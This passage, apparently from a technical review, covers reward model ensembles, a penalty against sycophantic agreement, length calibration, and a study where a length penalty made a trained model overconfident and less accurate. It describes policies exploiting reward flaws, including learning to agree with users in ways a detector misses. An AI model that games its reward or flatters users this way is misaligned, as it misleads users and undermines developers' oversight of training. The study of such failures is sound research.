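In tests with real models, averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models gave modest gains. Afrin and Shihab took 120 school mathematics problems, drew 32 answers to each from a very small language model, and used reward models to select one. The average of five reward models selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so the ensemble selected a wrong answer for most of the problems where a correct one was available.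 None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average.

### A penalty for agreement

A developer who knows which feature the reward model overrates can subtract something from the score of answers that have it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from making the policy more sycophantic than the starting model. For a prompt where the user is wrong, the penalty on agreeing answers is

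λ = max{0, (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, as before. If agreement always adds 0.62 to the score, λ is 0.62 at every β. When the scores vary, the penalty depends on β and can be positive even if the average gap is negative. Applied to the ten confident answers, the formula gives 0.30 at β = 1, although their average gap is −0.09.

This penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among those that agree with users no more often than the starting model does. The effects of other preferences in the reward, such as one for clear writing, therefore change as little as possible. But the penalty only prevents agreement from increasing, so if the starting model endorses half of its users' false beliefs and the reward favours agreement, the corrected policy will still endorse half of them.

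Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be slow, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts where the user is wrong. Both versions require a way to identify those prompts and detect agreement. A reply can endorse a belief by omission, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

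### Calibrating for length after training

Post-hoc calibration corrects the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. To correct for length, the developer scores a large set of answers, estimates how much the score rises with length, and subtracts that amount from each score. Suppose the estimate is 0.2 points per 100 tokens. An answer of 300 tokens that scored 2.0 falls to 1.4, and an answer of 100 tokens that scored 1.7 falls to 1.5, so the shorter answer now scores higher. Some versions fit a curve instead of a straight line.

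Correcting for length can remove too much. If longer answers in the set are also more thorough, the estimated effect of length includes some of the value of thoroughness, and subtracting it penalises thoroughness as well as length. The newer reward models that did worse on long correct answers in Fein and colleagues' tests may have been overcorrected in this way.

A correction can also fail in use after passing its own test. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that subtracting the fitted line removes the linear link between score and length only on the answers used to fit it. The policy then writes different answers, where the link may be stronger, weaker or reversed. They report this problem with two published length corrections across five reward models.

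### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues also tested how a length penalty affects the rest of a policy's behaviour. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each version four times.

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it had to answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to the starting model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias moves the policy towards another.

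The covariance result shows how this can happen even when the reward model does not reward confidence itself. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are long and half are short, and 40% of the long ones and 60% of the short ones sound confident. Suppose also that the reward depends only on length, and that β times the penalty on a long answer is 2. Long answers then fall from 50% to 12% of the total, and confident answers rise from 50% to 58% because short answers were more often confident than long ones.

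Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Part of the effect may simply be that shorter answers have less room for caveats, or for the reasoning that helps a model reach the right answer. The penalties were also severe. If the reward model's points have their usual Bradley–Terry meaning, a 4-point gap between two answers means that 98% of people would choose the better one. A lighter penalty might cause less damage. The experiment also covers only one language model and one reward model.

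Corrections are ordinarily tested on a fixed set of answers, and such a test would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overcorrects or substitutes another bias. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the policy may produce new answers outside it. They also examined 30 published methods for correcting preference-based training and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had worked.

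They recommend optimising at least two different language models against the corrected reward, by best-of-N selection or by training, and examining the resulting answers. Developers should measure correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together, even if they meant to correct only one of them.
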